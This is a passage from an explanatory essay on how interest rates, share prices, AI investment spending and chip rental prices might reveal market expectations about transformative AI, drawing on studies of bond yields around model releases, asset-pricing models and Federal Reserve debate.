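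They then use a version of the interest-rate formula to estimate how much beliefs would have had to change. They use forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates, for years more than a decade ahead. In their model, a change in expected growth or in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome shifts all these rates by the same amount, while greater uncertainty about long-run growth lowers the more distant rates most. The average release lowered the rates by about 0.098 percentage points, and any extra fall in the more distant rates was no larger than chance would produce. So in this model, growing uncertainty does not explain the fall in yields.

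If lower expected growth accounts for the whole shift, and γ is 2, the average release reduced expected growth in spending by 0.049 points a year. If extreme outcomes account for the whole shift, the average release reduced their annual probability by 0.098 points. A mixture of the two would fit equally well.

Both figures are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so investors must have started with a chance at least that high, or about one in four per decade. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible. They therefore consider explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields, such as safer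 government debt or extra saving by the wealthy households that gain most from AI.

Andrews and Farboodi were more willing to trust this kind of model in their July 2025 draft. That draft used only releases from 2023 and 2024, and only 15 dates had a full window. Yields fell by more than 12 basis points, and the model's estimate of the average effect was 0.066 points of yearly growth with γ at 2, or 0.132 points of yearly extreme-outcome risk. They were surprised that yields did not move more than usual around releases but did move down more consistently. If investors were learning about AI, one would expect large moves in both directions. By 2026 they had added the Metaculus split and no longer committed to the first draft's pessimistic reading.

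### Open and closed models

The result also depends on which companies are in the sample. Almost all the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied are closed models, which developers keep on their own computers and sell access to. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, modify and run the models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the analysis with 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

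Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the open ones. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero. The evidence for the fall is stronger, with p-values of 0.01 or below, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the rise. In some further tests, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the difference between closed and open releases mostly remained.

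This difference between open and closed models is hard to explain if yields respond to how close transformative AI is. The two kinds of model use similar technology, and if better models bring explosive growth or extinction nearer, yields should move the same way whether or not the weights are public. Open models do tend to be weaker than closed ones, and many come from China. But when Björkegren divided the releases by quality, by distance from the best model of the day or by country of origin, none of these consistently explained the difference.

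Dividing the releases by Metaculus forecasts did not explain it either, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. The conflict may come partly from the sample, which mixed open and closed releases. Among closed releases alone, yields fell more around those that brought forecasts forward, although Björkegren calls the estimate extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

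One possible explanation, suggested by Björkegren, is that open models let many kinds of firm build their own AI systems, which could raise demand for loans, while established technology companies can pay for much of their investment themselves. If so, the yields reflect who will invest in AI and who will profit from it, and forecasters can learn little from them about when transformative AI will arrive. The release dates of open and closed models might also coincide with different kinds of unrelated news, and 47 releases are too few to rule this out.

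### Release days and the rise in the natural rate

Both studies used windows of three to six weeks on either side of a release, which leaves plenty of time for unrelated news to affect the results. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used three-day windows, from the day before a release to the day after, reasoning that investors with money at stake will quickly work out what the news means. They examined 26 release dates up to September 2025, nearly all of which are also in the Andrews and Farboodi sample.

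Christensen and Rudebusch wanted to know why the natural rate, r*, had risen, and they tracked it with four daily estimates. Each estimate starts from bond yields and uses a statistical model to remove the extra return that investors demand for tying up their money for years. Some also remove the extra return for holding a bond that is harder to sell. The remainder is the average real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The researchers then added up only the daily changes that fell inside the windows around AI model releases.

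The four estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025, but fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points over the days around AI releases. This agrees with the direction that Andrews and Farboodi found, using windows that leave less room for other news. The evidence is modest, since only one of the four estimates is significant at the 5% level.

In the three-day windows, the real yield on lending from year five to year ten fell by an average of 0.84 basis points a day over 75 days, or 63 basis points in total. The r* estimates fell by an average of 28 basis points. So less than half of the drop in the yield reflects lower expected interest rates, and most of the rest is a drop in the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. The 63-point figure is noisy, but if it is roughly right, models that attribute the whole fall to expected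 growth overstate its effect.

AI news therefore did not cause the rise in r*, at least on release days. News about government deficits added about 23 basis points on average, and r* fell by the same amount around Federal Reserve meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Part of it came before ChatGPT existed, so optimism about generative AI cannot fully explain it. They also allow that investors may absorb AI news gradually, through earnings calls, rumours and the technology's spread into ordinary use. In that case AI could have raised r* over the years even though r* fell around the releases.

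### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, disagree about how AI will affect r*. In a 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, Governor Michael Barr argued that AI would probably raise r*, because firms would need to invest heavily to use it and households expecting higher wages might save less. The year before, Barr had modestly raised his own estimate of r*, citing higher productivity.

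Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, expect AI to allow lower interest rates. They argue that it lowers production costs and so holds down inflation however strong demand is. Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary". As Christensen and Rudebusch describe this view, the economy's capacity grows so fast that the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy, which in effect means a lower neutral rate (r*).

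Barr and Warsh disagree largely about timing. If AI raises the economy's productive capacity by 2% next year and households and firms, expecting to be richer, spend 3% more, the Fed has to raise rates to prevent inflation. If they spend only 1% more, the Fed has to cut rates to keep workers and machines busy. Barr expects spending to grow faster than capacity, and Warsh expects the opposite.

So far 2026 has looked more like Barr's case. In October, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) described the Fed chair's position as a long-run bet, made while AI was adding to inflation. Warsh had already said in September that borrowing by the largest cloud-computing companies was helping to push up Treasury yields, according to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026). These companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and were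 on course for far more in 2026. The Fed raised its policy rate unanimously on 16 September. *Is Kevin Warsh a Dove or a Hawk?* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the chair's changes of tone that year to stress in the Treasury market, which inflation figures alone could not explain.

Both sides could be right at different times, with AI raising real rates while companies build data centres and lowering them once the new capacity is in use. A forecaster would then need to know which phase the economy was in to interpret a change in rates.

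### What a real rate near three per cent shows

The ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bond yielded 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), up from a monthly figure of 2.04% in May (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*). In August the government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since October 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

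A rise in yields of nine-tenths of a percentage point in about seven months fits the textbook prediction, but it also has several explanations that do not involve transformative AI. *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed* (Campbell, 2026) points to competition from the debt that technology companies are issuing to build AI infrastructure. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* attributes the rise to worry that inflation would force the Fed to raise rates. Ordinary policy news can also move yields as much as AI news does. When the Treasury announced in August that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, 30-year yields briefly fell by about nine basis points, close to the average fall around a model release.

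The level of the real rate is easier to interpret than its rise. In the benchmark from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3% and 30% growth gives 31%. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth about $74 if growth stays at 2%, and about $18 if growth jumps to 30% after five years. An investor who gives the jump a 50% chance would pay about $46, a yield of 7.7%. Today's yield is far below that, so in this model investors as a group put the chance of explosive growth within five years well below 50%.

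Smaller probabilities are much harder to rule out. In the same calculation, a one-in-eight chance raises the yield by only one percentage point, to 4%. The estimates of r* rose by about that much after 2020 for reasons nobody has identified. Today's rate could therefore reflect a one-in-eight chance, if it would otherwise be about 2%, or it could reflect no such chance.

In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offered two explanations for low interest rates: either transformative AI was far off or the market was wrong. Critics soon proposed a third, that the traders who set bond prices have no view on transformative AI. Prices can reflect only beliefs that traders hold, so a trader who has never estimated the probability of explosive growth adds no information about it. Some critics cited early 2020, when share prices did not fall until weeks after close observers could see a pandemic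 coming.

Defenders of the essay reply that not every trader needs a view on transformative AI for bond prices to reflect it. If long-term rates were plainly too low, a few well-funded investors could borrow cheaply for decades or bet against long bonds, and their trades would push yields up. Anyone who says traders are ignoring transformative AI is therefore also making the strong claim that investors are missing a chance to profit in one of the most heavily traded markets in the world.

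The reply assumes that the bet is worth making, but it may not be. The bet may take a decade to pay off, and investors who have borrowed to make it can run out of money first. If AI kills everyone without much warning, the bet never pays off. Some of the contracts investors might use hardly trade. One reader of the essay spent nearly two months trying to sell an interest-rate futures contract for December 2032, at lower and lower prices, apparently without finding a buyer.

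Even people who hold alarming views may gain little by acting on them. For example, someone with $5 million to spend over 50 years might think there is an even chance that the world will end in five. If γ is 1 and money earns no interest, their best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 throughout. This large change in behaviour is worth only about as much to them as spending 3% more every year. A modest cost of borrowing could cancel that benefit.

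Studies of AI model releases suggest that long-term yields behave differently around releases. This is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that bond traders ignore AI entirely. But traders could be responding to company borrowing or tax revenue, without any opinion on explosive growth or extinction.

The falls in yields are also a small problem for the defenders. In an efficient market, surprises should cancel out over time, because investors who expect good news have already paid for it. Yet a trader who bought 20-year bonds three weeks before every release would have gained an average of roughly 2% more than usual each time. Release dates are hard to predict, and the 30 releases may have brought a run of surprises in one direction by chance. But if the pattern continues, it will be evidence that bond investors are slow to learn about AI.

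A forecaster can allow for these doubts with the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of rates as low as today's is 80% if transformative AI is not near. If it is near, the chance is 20% when traders are pricing it in and still 80% when they are ignoring it. Someone certain that traders would price it in would cut a 20% forecast that transformative AI is near to about 6%. Someone who thinks traders are equally likely to ignore it or price it in would cut the forecast only to about 14%. Anyone who also thinks AI could lower the yields on safe bonds, as it seems to have done around these releases, should cut the forecast by less.

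## Share prices and AI investment: larger profits against higher discount rates

A government bond pays a fixed sum, so its price depends mainly on how heavily investors discount the future. A share's price also depends on its future dividends, which can grow with the economy. When news suggests that transformative AI is closer, investors expect larger profits, which raises share prices. But they also discount those profits at a higher rate, for the same reasons that the news should raise interest rates, and this lowers share prices. Economists have not settled which effect is larger, so a rise or fall in the stock market does not by itself show whether investors expect transformative AI.

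### How faster growth can lower share prices

Suppose a share's dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors discount future money at a rate r. Each extra year of waiting makes a dividend larger by g but makes it count for less by r, so its value today shrinks at the rate r − g. Adding up all future dividends gives the price-dividend ratio, the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of yearly dividends:

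P/D = 1/(r − g)

With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 2%, the ratio is 1/0.06, or 16.7.

The discount rate itself depends on growth. If dividends grow as fast as everyone's spending, and there is no uncertainty or extinction risk, the interest-rate formula reduces to r = ρ + γg. Substituting this into the ratio gives

P/D = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Each extra percentage point of growth adds one point to dividend growth and γ points to the discount rate. Share prices therefore fall if γ is above 1 and rise if it is below 1. The table assumes impatience (ρ) of 4%.

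| γ | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 5% growth | Change in share prices when the news arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 11.1 | down by a third |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | none |
| ½ | 33.3 | 66.7 | double |

Shareholders with a γ of 2 lose a third of their wealth on learning that the economy will grow faster for ever, because they all want to spend some of their future income now and try to sell shares to do it. The price falls until people are content to hold the shares again. It then grows by 5% a year instead of 2%, and after about 13 years it is higher than it would have been without the news.

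The formula works poorly for explosive growth. If growth jumped permanently to 30%, prices would fall by more than 80% with γ at 2. With γ at ½, prices have no finite value once growth reaches 8%.

In this formula, γ acts as the inverse of the EIS, which determines the direction of the effect. In Wachter and Wachter's model, where the EIS is 1, a claim on all future spending costs 49.5 times current spending at every level of risk aversion, with or without an AI boom.

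Chow and colleagues point out that macroeconomists usually assume an EIS below one and specialists in asset prices usually assume one above it. They cite an estimate of 0.1, which comes from the choices of mortgage borrowers. At that value the move from 2% to 5% growth would cut share prices by more than half. Yet their own estimates from bond yields put γ at about 0.53, an EIS of nearly 2, and the same news would then raise share prices by about 85%. Their verdict that equities are a much more ambiguous guide than interest rates seems right on this ground alone. (One sentence in their paper states the condition on the EIS backwards, but the example with 0.1 has it the right way round.)

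Chow and colleagues regard extinction risk as the most important reason for doubt. A yearly chance of extinction raises the discount rate without raising dividends, so it lowers share prices whatever γ is. With γ at ½, a yearly chance of 1.5% would cancel the whole gain from faster growth in the table. Hopes and fears about AI can therefore move share prices in opposite directions. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Halperin contrasted this with interest rates.

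If γ is above 1, though, hopes and fears about AI both lower share prices. The ambiguity therefore comes largely from uncertainty about γ, and a forecaster with a firm view on γ would face less of it. Comparing shares with bonds also removes some of the ambiguity, because extinction would wipe out both and so does not explain a gap between their expected returns.

### The whole market, AI firms and the firms they displace

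The calculation so far treats the stock market as a claim on the whole economy, but an index includes only publicly traded companies. In 1999 the economists Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic used this fact to explain the slump in US share prices in the early 1970s. They argued that investors foresaw the rise of information technology and marked down the firms it would hurt, while the firms that would profit from it had not yet been founded or listed.

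Chow and colleagues raise the same problem for AI. If investors expect a privately held company to build the technology, the gains may not appear in any share index. Even a listed company that builds it may not keep its profits, because a government could nationalise it or the company could have promised to give away profits above some limit.

Shares in AI firms can rise while the market as a whole falls. Suppose γ is 2 and growth rises from 2% to 5%, so that the discount rate rises from 8% to 14% and the whole market's price-dividend ratio falls from 16.7 to 11.1. Suppose also that AI firms pay a third of all dividends, and that investors expect those dividends to grow by 15% a year for ten years and by 5% a year after that. The other firms lose business to AI, and their dividends shrink by 5% a year. The AI firms' ratio then rises from 16.7 to 22.8, a gain of 37%, while the other firms'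 ratio falls to 5.3, a loss of 68%. The average, weighted by dividends, is 11.1, which matches the simple formula's result for the whole market.

In this example, the index crashes even though shares in AI firms boom. The gap between AI firms and other firms widens whatever happens to the discount rate, because both groups share it, so the gap is a better candidate for a signal with a known direction. But AI firms can also pull ahead by selling a profitable product, even when no economic transformation is in prospect.

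### AI shares as insurance against AI

Shares in AI firms might also be expensive because investors are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds on work by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, who showed in 2012 that innovation can enrich newcomers at the expense of existing workers and investors. People cannot buy shares in firms that do not exist yet, so they insure themselves with the closest substitute, shares in growing companies, and accept a lower return for that protection.

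Chen applies this to a sudden leap in AI that has a small chance of happening each year. The leap raises total spending by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by a quarter. Dividends more than triple at AI firms and rise by a fifth at other firms. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the leap as before it, so shares that pay large dividends then are valuable. The table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios, which would be 9.5 for both kinds of firm if the leap were impossible.

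| Yearly chance of the leap | AI firms | Other firms | AI firms, if a fifth of leaps cause extinction | Other firms, if a fifth of leaps cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Both kinds of share become more expensive as the leap becomes more likely, although γ is far above 1 and prices would fall under the simple formula. They rise because of displacement. If the household kept its usual fraction of the economy, it would be 50% richer after the leap, an extra dollar would be worth a fifth as much to it, and a 1% yearly chance of the leap would lower both ratios to roughly 9. Whether shares rise or fall therefore depends on whether their buyers expect to gain or lose from AI.

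Whether the equity premium rises or falls also depends on the model. In Wachter and Wachter's model, booms make everyone richer, so shares pay best when people least need the money, and investors demand a higher return for holding them. With risk aversion of 3, the premium rises from 0.4% to 3.5% in the limiting case where AI dominates the economy, in addition to the half-point rise in the safe rate. If AI reaches only about 8% of the economy, the premium barely changes. In Chen's model, AI shares are a form of insurance for the household, so it accepts a lower return on them.

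According to the abstract of Chen's paper, Chen wrote a preface, an outline and a set of 25 tests, and AI agents generated almost everything else. In the preface, Chen warns that the agents made minor mathematical errors and that one proposition, on whether households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. The pricing result does not depend on that proposition, and readers can check the ratios for the other firms by hand using the published formula.

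Chen notes that the premium on AI shares would largely vanish if ordinary investors could buy founders' stakes and other private holdings, so it should shrink as private AI companies list their shares. It should also shrink if investors come to expect governments to compensate people whom AI displaces. As evidence for the premium, Chen cites the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, which has gained roughly 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. But faster earnings growth explains part of that gap, so it is weak evidence that fear of AI has raised share prices.

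### When overvaluation pays for real capital

A crash in AI shares would not show that the technology had failed. In 2009 Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that share prices can rise and then fall as investors learn about a new technology, even when it succeeds. While few firms use the technology, its failure would hurt few people, so investors demand little extra return for the risk. As the whole economy adopts it, everybody bears the risk, and investors demand a higher return, which can push prices down.

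Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, adds that high share prices can change how the economy later develops. In the model, firms invest more when the stock market values their equipment above its replacement cost. AI equipment does work that people used to do, so income shifts towards the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers the return that capital has to earn. For example, if the owners' rate of impatience is 4%, that return can fall to 2% once they are wealthy enough.

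The economy can then settle in either of two lasting states, one with little AI capital and a higher interest rate, or one with a lot of AI capital and a lower rate. If shares are priced correctly, an economy that starts below the threshold between these states stays below it, because returns would not justify, at every step, the share prices needed to finance the move to the high-capital state.

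Over-optimism can push the economy across the threshold. If investors overestimate the return on AI capital, share prices rise, investment speeds up, and competition for funds pushes up interest rates. The error shrinks as evidence comes in. In the learning rule that Caballero uses, an overestimate of 3 points might fall to 1.5 points after four years and to 0.75 after twelve. If the economy crosses the threshold before too much of the optimism fades, share prices drop but the capital remains, and interest rates settle below where they began. If not, the boom collapses and the economy drifts back toward where it started.

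High share prices are temporary whether or not the transition succeeds, because both lasting states have the same ratio of market value to replacement cost. A fall in AI shares is therefore weak evidence about whether the transition has succeeded. The amount of capital already in place is better evidence, but Caballero's figures are illustrative and can't be used to locate the threshold.

The mechanism also depends on the capital lasting. Wachter and Wachter point to American railways, whose track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Owners abandoned about 63% of the track, but only decades later, when cars and motorways had replaced many lines. Servers and AI chips wear out far faster. At the 25% yearly depreciation that Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a third of today's equipment would remain after a four-year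 slump. Buildings and power lines would last longer, but a crash in AI investment might leave behind much less than the railways did.

In Caballero's model, interest rates rise during the boom and fall afterwards, a pattern that resembles the argument among Federal Reserve officials about timing. Heavy investment and rising real yields in 2026 fit the boom phase, but the falls in yields around model releases do not, at least if those releases made investors more optimistic about the return on AI capital.

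### Capital spending as an implicit forecast

Companies' investment plans are more direct evidence of what they believe, since a data centre is a costly bet on future demand. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Wachter and Wachter work out what these bets imply.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the spending. Together they invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' figures for 2026 add up to about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US output. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027.

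To turn this into a forecast, they assume that the 2022 spending only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the firms then owned $620 billion of AI capital. In the model, firms want capital in proportion to productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor M they buy enough to reach M × 620 at once and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Total spending over the four years is

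620 × (0.25 + (M − 1) + 0.75M)

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 gives an M of about 2.7. The investments lose money unless AI productivity has risen by roughly that much.

The AI sector began at only about 3% of the economy, so a boom by a factor of 2.7 adds, by itself, about 5% to US output by 2030, or 0.8% a year. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, and far less than explosive growth of 30% a year. Wachter and Wachter also suppose an even chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more boom takes the total gain to about 20%, and two take it to 58%, or about 8% a year. Spending on today's scale can therefore be sensible even if nobody expects explosive growth.

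Investment in AI can also fall when AI has not disappointed. In the model, yearly investment drops from $1.09 trillion in 2027 to about $441 billion after 2030 if no further boom arrives, because firms then only replace what wears out. After two more booms, it would be about $3.2 trillion. Continued growth in spending beyond 2030 would therefore be much better evidence of transformation than the current level of spending, but a decline would not rule out that AI had already made the sector far more productive.

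Wachter and Wachter also estimate expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, but they derive it mostly from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 paid dividends of 1.06% of its price. Wachter and Wachter add a 5% equity premium to the 2.7% yield on 30-year inflation-linked bonds, which gives a discount rate of about 8%. The dividend yield equals the discount rate minus expected dividend growth, which implies that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. The paper then uses capital spending to convert this growth rate into a frequency of booms. If each boom multiplies productivity by 2.7, a 4% chance of a boom each year gives average growth of 7%.

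There are two reasons to treat the 7% with caution. It depends on an assumed equity premium that nobody observes directly, and each percentage point off that premium lowers the growth rate by a point. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, because it takes the discount rate as given, as if global investors set it independently of American growth. If the model's own households set share prices, then with an EIS of 1 the ratio would stay at 49.5 however much growth they expected, and a high ratio would not be evidence about growth.

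Fear of falling behind can also drive investment. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a forum post about Maresca's earlier paper, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that "there will be overbuild" and that "everybody's going to race". Suppose five firms compete for a market that will bring the winner $300 billion, and each believes it has a one-in-three chance of winning. Each would willingly spend $80 billion for an expected $100 billion. Together they would spend $400 billion, so an observer who took the total as a forecast of the market's size would overestimate what the firms expect.

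A company may even invest without expecting any new profit, to protect its existing business. If that business is worth $500 billion and the company sees a 20% risk of losing it by not investing, it should be willing to spend up to $100 billion to remove that risk.

Wachter and Wachter test the race explanation by repeating the calculation on each firm's own spending, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each firm still appears to expect a large gain. But this test doesn't address the defensive motive, because a firm may spend to protect an old business without expecting such a gain. Spending could also understate expectations, since cautious managers, or firms that hold back capacity to keep prices high, would invest less than their beliefs justify. On balance, heavy spending is good evidence that executives take AI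 seriously as a business, but weaker evidence that they expect it to transform the economy.

### Valuations in late 2026

Common measures of how expensive shares are gave conflicting results in November 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026), investors were paying 17.7 times the profits that analysts expected for the next twelve months, the lowest figure since November 2023. The ten-year average was 19.1. Analysts had raised their profit estimates by 34% during 2026, while share prices had risen by 7%.

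The Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, stood near 39, according to The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted article *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026). That is more than double its long-run average. The ratio of prices to expected profits was lower because expected profits were about 2.2 times their ten-year average, so shares were cheap only if the forecasts held. Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026) treats a high Shiller ratio as a sign of lower long-run returns, not of an imminent crash.

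The growth that share prices seem to imply depends heavily on whether it is calculated from profits or dividends. With a real yield of 2.95% and the same 5% equity premium that Wachter and Wachter use, the discount rate is again about 8%. Profits were about 5.6% of share prices, so if firms paid out all their profits to shareholders, investors would need to expect growth of only 2.3% a year, an ordinary rate. Counting dividends alone gives about 7%. The true figure is probably in between, because firms keep some profits to expand and also return cash by buying back their own shares.

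The fall in the forward ratio during 2026, from about 22 to 17.7, is just as hard to interpret. Ten-year real yields rose by about 0.9 points between May and early December, and a rise of that size in the discount rate would by itself lower a ratio of 22 to about 18.5. The Culled Criterion links the fall to a sell-off in AI shares. Analysts were raising their profit forecasts over the year, so lower expected profits for the next twelve months cannot explain it. Investors must have discounted future profits more heavily or doubted that the profits would last. The price formula predicts heavier discounting after news of faster growth when γ is above 1.

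## Chip and compute prices: growing demand against growing supply

Much of the money technology companies invest in AI buys chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. If AI is about to do the work of many people, the chips it runs on should become more valuable, and their price could be an early signal. But prices could instead fall, because better software lets customers do the same work with fewer chips and factories keep producing more and faster ones. The expected direction depends on how strongly demand responds to cheaper AI and on which price a forecaster is watching.

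### Four prices of computing

The purchase price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during that year's shortage, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on financial contracts for computing. The newer B200 costs more. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a quote of $600,000 for a server with eight of them, or $75,000 each with a share of the networking and other parts. Buyers compare the price with the rent they expect the chip to earn over several years, so it depends on forecasts. Nvidia also has a lot of control over the price because it holds over 80% of the market.

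The rent is what a customer pays to use a given chip for an hour. It varies widely even for identical chips. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports September 2026 prices for H100s of $1.99 to $3.49 an hour at a specialist cloud company and about $6.90 at Microsoft and Amazon.

The price of computation is the cost of a fixed number of arithmetic operations. A new chip that costs three times as much as the old one but calculates six times as fast halves this price. In *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn't*, Poleg charts a steep fall in the price of computation since 2010 alone alongside a steady rise in the cost of employing people, but warns that a unit of computation and a unit of labor are not equivalent amounts of work.

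The last price is for a fixed amount of AI output, usually a million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) from a model of a given quality. It falls when computation gets cheaper or when developers find ways to get the same quality from less computation.

The price of output can therefore fall while the rent for an old chip rises. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and generates a million tokens in that hour. Developers then build a smaller model that is just as good, and the same chip generates ten million an hour. If the rent doubles to $4, a million tokens cost $0.40 instead of $2, before the AI company's profit margin.

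### One demand curve, two directions

Suppose there are N chips, and each produces e units of AI output per hour. Buyers want A × p^(−ε) units in total, where p is the price of a unit, ε is the price elasticity of demand and A is the size of the market. The price settles where buyers want exactly the e × N units that the chips produce. If AI companies compete away their profit margins, a chip earns e × p an hour, so its rent R is

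R = A^(1/ε) · N^(−1/ε) · e^(1−1/ε)

| Change | Rent if ε = 2 | Rent if ε = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip produces twice as much (e doubles) | up 41% | down 50% |
| The number of chips doubles (N doubles) | down 29% | down 75% |
| Buyers want twice as much at any price (A doubles) | up 41% | up 300% |

When e doubles, each chip produces twice as much, and the extra output lowers the price per unit. If ε is 2, the price falls by 29% and revenue per chip rises. If ε is ½, the price falls by 75% and revenue per chip halves.

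Hardware and software progress therefore affect old chips differently. Better software raises e on every chip, so its effect on rents depends on ε. A faster new chip works like an increase in N, because a chip that does the work of four H100s competes with existing H100s just as four more H100s would. That lowers the H100's rent whatever ε is.

The formula assumes a fixed number of chips. If manufacturers could supply any number at a constant cost per chip, the rent would not change, and the number of chips would vary in proportion to e^(ε−1). Doubling e would then double the number of chips in use if ε is 2 and cut it by 29% if ε is ½, and the electricity they use would move in the same direction.

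The best available estimate of ε is close to one, where the sign changes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found short-run elasticities just above one. With ε at 1.1, doubling e raises rents by only about 7%. Demand may respond more over several years, as firms redesign their products around cheap AI. In a model by Zhang and Zhang, summarised by Galileo Research (2026), ε is above one because falling prices lead firms to use far more computing on each task, through longer reasoning and teams of AI agents.

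Market data alone do not settle the question. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the average price of tokens fell by 39% from the month before, while paid use rose by 79% and spending by 8%. If lower prices caused all the extra use, ε is about 1.2. But spending had grown by 40% in October, so some of the increase in use would probably have happened anyway. If use would have grown by 20% at unchanged prices, ε is about 0.8, and better software should lower rents.

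### The chip as a worker

If AI can do a person's whole job, that person's wage helps show what a chip is worth. In *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that an H100 able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year (about $28.50 an hour), the going rate for such engineers. In November 2026 an H100 rented for about $3.10 an hour, according to the index that the data firm Silicon Data publishes alongside its *LLM Token Expenditure Index*. The rent would have to rise about ninefold to reach Patel's figure.

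The size of the gap depends on how many chips it takes to do one engineer's work and on how quickly the value of engineering falls as machines do more of it. If it took nine chips, renting them would already cost as much as the engineer's wage. Suppose ten million engineers earn $250,000 each, and a hundred million chips then start doing the same work, each doing as much as one engineer. If the elasticity of demand for engineering is 2, the price of a year of engineering work falls to about $75,000, which is still nearly three times an H100's current annual rent. If the elasticity is ½, it falls to about $2,100, and the chips would be worth much less than they are today.

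Patel expects the value to hold up, citing the common view among economists that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run because new workers also create new work. That evidence comes from much smaller and slower changes in the number of workers, as Patel partly concedes. One reader replied that software is an unusually favourable case, because engineers can do the whole job on a computer. AI can speed up the design of a drug, but not the trial in patients.

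Another reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay pointed out that computing can become ten times more valuable without becoming ten times more expensive, because competing AI companies might pass the gains to customers. This is right if chips are plentiful. If they are scarce, the companies bid against each other for the same machines, and the gains go to the machines' owners. Patel estimates that Anthropic probably earns a margin of over 80% on running its Fable models, so it collects more than five dollars for each dollar it spends on computing. Computing rents could therefore rise severalfold before Anthropic lost money on those sales.

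The supply of chips is growing fast. Patel puts the growth in AI computing at about threefold a year, the product of three factors:

- 1.4 from denser chips
- 1.2 from new factories
- 1.8 from AI taking over production lines that used to serve phones and other devices

Patel expects AI to use 86% of the most advanced chip production lines by the end of 2027, up from 60%, so taking a larger share of these lines will soon stop adding to the supply of AI chips. Without that source of growth, supply would grow only about 1.7-fold a year, and a shortage of the machines that print chips limits new factories until at least 2030. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year.

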